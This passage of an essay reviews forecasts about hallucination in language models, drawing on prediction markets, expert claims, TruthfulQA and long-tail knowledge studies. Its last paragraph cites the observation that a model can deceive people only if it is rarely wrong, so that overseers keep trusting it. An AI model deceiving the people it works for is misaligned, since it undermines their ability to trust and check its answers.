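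The other question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), compared new models with GPT-4 at its release and had a deadline of 30 June 2025. It resolved "No". Metaculus forecasters had put the chance at 80% in December 2024, and came down to 10% by the end. Their overall score was −85.7. For a yes-or-no question, the site averages this quantity over the question's lifetime:

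**score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)**

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who always said 50% would score zero. A score of −85.7 corresponds to p = 0.28, so the group did about as badly as someone who said 72% "Yes" throughout.

The forecasts may have been off by only a few weeks. GPT-4o's rate of false claims in ChatGPT was 2.9 times GPT-5's. If GPT-4o's rate was half of GPT-4's, the combined reduction would be nearly sixfold. But the two reductions come from different tests, and GPT-5 improved much less when answering from memory.

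Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* found that most forecasts about AI in general for 2025 also overestimated progress, though people who make bold short-term forecasts are more likely to be optimists. None of the dozens of predictions it collected is about hallucination.

### Was it unfixable?

The linguist Emily Bender said in August 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable," calling it "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases" (Fortune, 2023). She is still right in the strictest sense, since no language model in general use has stopped making errors. OpenAI points out that a model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know," but nobody would want to use it.

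Bender's remark was about a mismatch between the technology and its uses, though, and developers can reduce it by changing the technology. They have since added search and trained some models to abstain. Whether the result is good enough depends on the use. A model that makes one false claim in every three responses may be fine for planning a holiday but not for writing a legal brief. Bender gave no date or error rate, so we can't tell from her forecast which uses would become safe.

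Marcus has made a narrower claim, that scaling up training alone would not solve hallucination. His biography in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* dates his first warning about hallucinations in large neural networks to 2001. The narrower claim has held up well. Larger models do recall more rare facts, but some of the largest drops in error rates came from models declining to answer or using search. The effect of scaling alone is hard to test further because developers usually change training methods along with model size.

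Pessimism grew after o3. In June 2025, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* concluded that making AI hallucination-free "may be a forever problem". GPT-5, released two months later, didn't disprove that claim, but it would have surprised anyone who expected errors to keep rising after o3.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he suspected that current models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways" (BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*). He also said that the comparison depends on how you measure hallucination. At another event he defined hallucination as confidently saying something wrong, and cited tests in which Claude models answered factual questions more accurately than people (Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025)).

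Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model hallucinates less often. Most people asked which Arkansas county contained a particular 79-acre farm in 1963 would say they didn't know. They would get no credit for accuracy, but they wouldn't have hallucinated by Amodei's definition. Models give many more correct answers to such questions than people do, and also many more wrong ones. The quiz results Amodei cited don't settle whether models hallucinate less than people, because a fair comparison would have to count people's abstentions.

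### A trend that reversed

Some research contains implicit forecasts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful, and in one family the largest model did 17% worse than a model one-sixtieth its size. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

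Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer errors from incomplete learning, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). But they expected "imitative falsehoods", which a model picks up because people often write them, to become more common as models got better at imitating text. In support of this, larger models did worse on the original questions but better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia.

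The test was somewhat unfair to large models. It counted uninformative answers such as "No comment" as truthful, and small models often gave uninformative answers. The researchers also removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But another family of models, which the researchers hadn't used to filter the questions, showed the same trend.

The trend later reversed. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because developers train them to be truthful. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers. A forecast that extended the 2021 trend would have been wrong, but the 2021 paper warned only against relying on scaling alone. It recommended fine-tuning and better prompts, and suggested adding retrieval. Trends also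 reversed on other tasks, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) concluded that scaling trends predict the behavior of larger models less reliably than researchers had thought.

### A quadrillion parameters

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made a more exact extrapolation. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

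To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to certain questions. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents to begin with. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

They then plotted accuracy on rare questions against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need about one quadrillion parameters to reach competitive accuracy, roughly 5,700 times as many as the largest BLOOM model has.

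Nobody has built such a model, so the figure is untested. It looks too high as a forecast of what developers would need, because it assumes they keep training models in the same way. Active Reading has since shown that better training can partly make up for size. Smith and colleagues' estimate for a rare research topic was also far lower, in the tens of trillions, though they used a different task.

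Kandpal and colleagues correctly expected retrieval to be more promising than larger models. GPT-5-thinking later got 95% of SimpleQA right with web search. They also implied that models without search would keep making errors on rare knowledge. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of later work, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found that scaling had improved average performance but that failures on rare, specialized and cultural knowledge persisted.

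### What the forecasters left out

Altman and Suleyman spoke before there was a good common test. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, when models had already largely mastered older tests such as TriviaQA, according to its *Introducing SimpleQA*. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that confident people prefer claims like "AIs can never reason" to claims that a result could refute, such as that AI will never beat a human at Go. Forecasts that hallucination will be "largely eliminated" or is "not fixable" are similarly hard to refute.

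Many forecasters also didn't specify how the improvement would happen. Considering only model size would have missed the effect of search, and considering only knowledge would have missed the effect of models declining to answer. These omissions made pessimists too pessimistic about answers with browsing and may have made optimists too optimistic about answers from memory.

Altman's prediction that people would stop talking about hallucination also left out the growing use of AI models, which can raise the number of errors lawyers and editors see even as the error rate falls.

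### Questions that are still open

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, traders in November 2025 saw an 8% chance that hallucinations would be fixed by the end of that year (*Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025*). Their estimate for the end of 2028 fell from 58% in November 2024 to 40% in February 2026 (*Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028*), even though ChatGPT's error rates dropped sharply over that period.

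Traders may have disagreed about what "fixed" means. The question's creator suggested accepting a reputable report of a 95% reduction in hallucination, and later said that products with web search would count. One trader proposed a limit of about 3% wrong answers on SimpleQA, with more than half the questions attempted. But SimpleQA's answer key contains mistakes, so even a perfect model might exceed that limit.

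Manifold's question *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model* has a clearer test. By 31 December 2026, a leading OpenAI model must, without search, decline SimpleQA questions at least five times as often as it answers them incorrectly. This means a guess rate of at most 17%, ignoring partly right answers. GPT-5-thinking's was about 89%. The few traders put the chance at 63% in March 2026, which now looks too high, as GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate on AA-Omniscience was 59% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, so the target is achievable, at least on that test.

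Traders also doubted that larger models would solve hallucination. In May 2025, traders in Manifold's market *By the year 2028, how will the Hallucination Problem have been solved* gave a 53% chance to "It won't be", 15% to internet and database access, and 9% to bigger models with more data and reinforcement learning.

### Forecasts of where errors will be

Very few forecasts distinguish obvious errors from subtle ones. One exception is the Manifold market *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs*, where traders bet on whether someone like Marcus will be able to find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager can answer but a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. They put the chance at 43% in October 2025.

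Traders gave a 40% chance that hallucination will be fixed by the end of 2028, and so a 60% chance that it won't, but only a 43% chance that obvious failures will remain. If these prices are consistent, the chance that hallucination persists without such obvious failures is between 17% and 57%. This only suggests a shift toward less obvious hallucinations, because the prices are four months apart and the obvious failures could include puzzles that have nothing to do with facts.

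A forecast's definition of hallucination can also hide a shift from one kind of error to another. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* counts inventing a book as a hallucination but excludes ordinary mistakes, so a model that stopped inventing books but often misreported real ones could count as no longer hallucinating. In April 2025, its six traders gave leading systems a 61% chance of still regularly hallucinating at the start of 2027 and a 42% chance at the start of 2030.

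The overseers' behavior also matters. Lin and colleagues observed in 2021 that a model can deceive people only if it is wrong fairly rarely, because otherwise they quickly stop trusting it. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best* is a market on whether people will come to believe AI answers even when they seem unreasonable. In April 2026 its five traders put the chance at 34% by the start of 2027 and 80% by the start of 2030.
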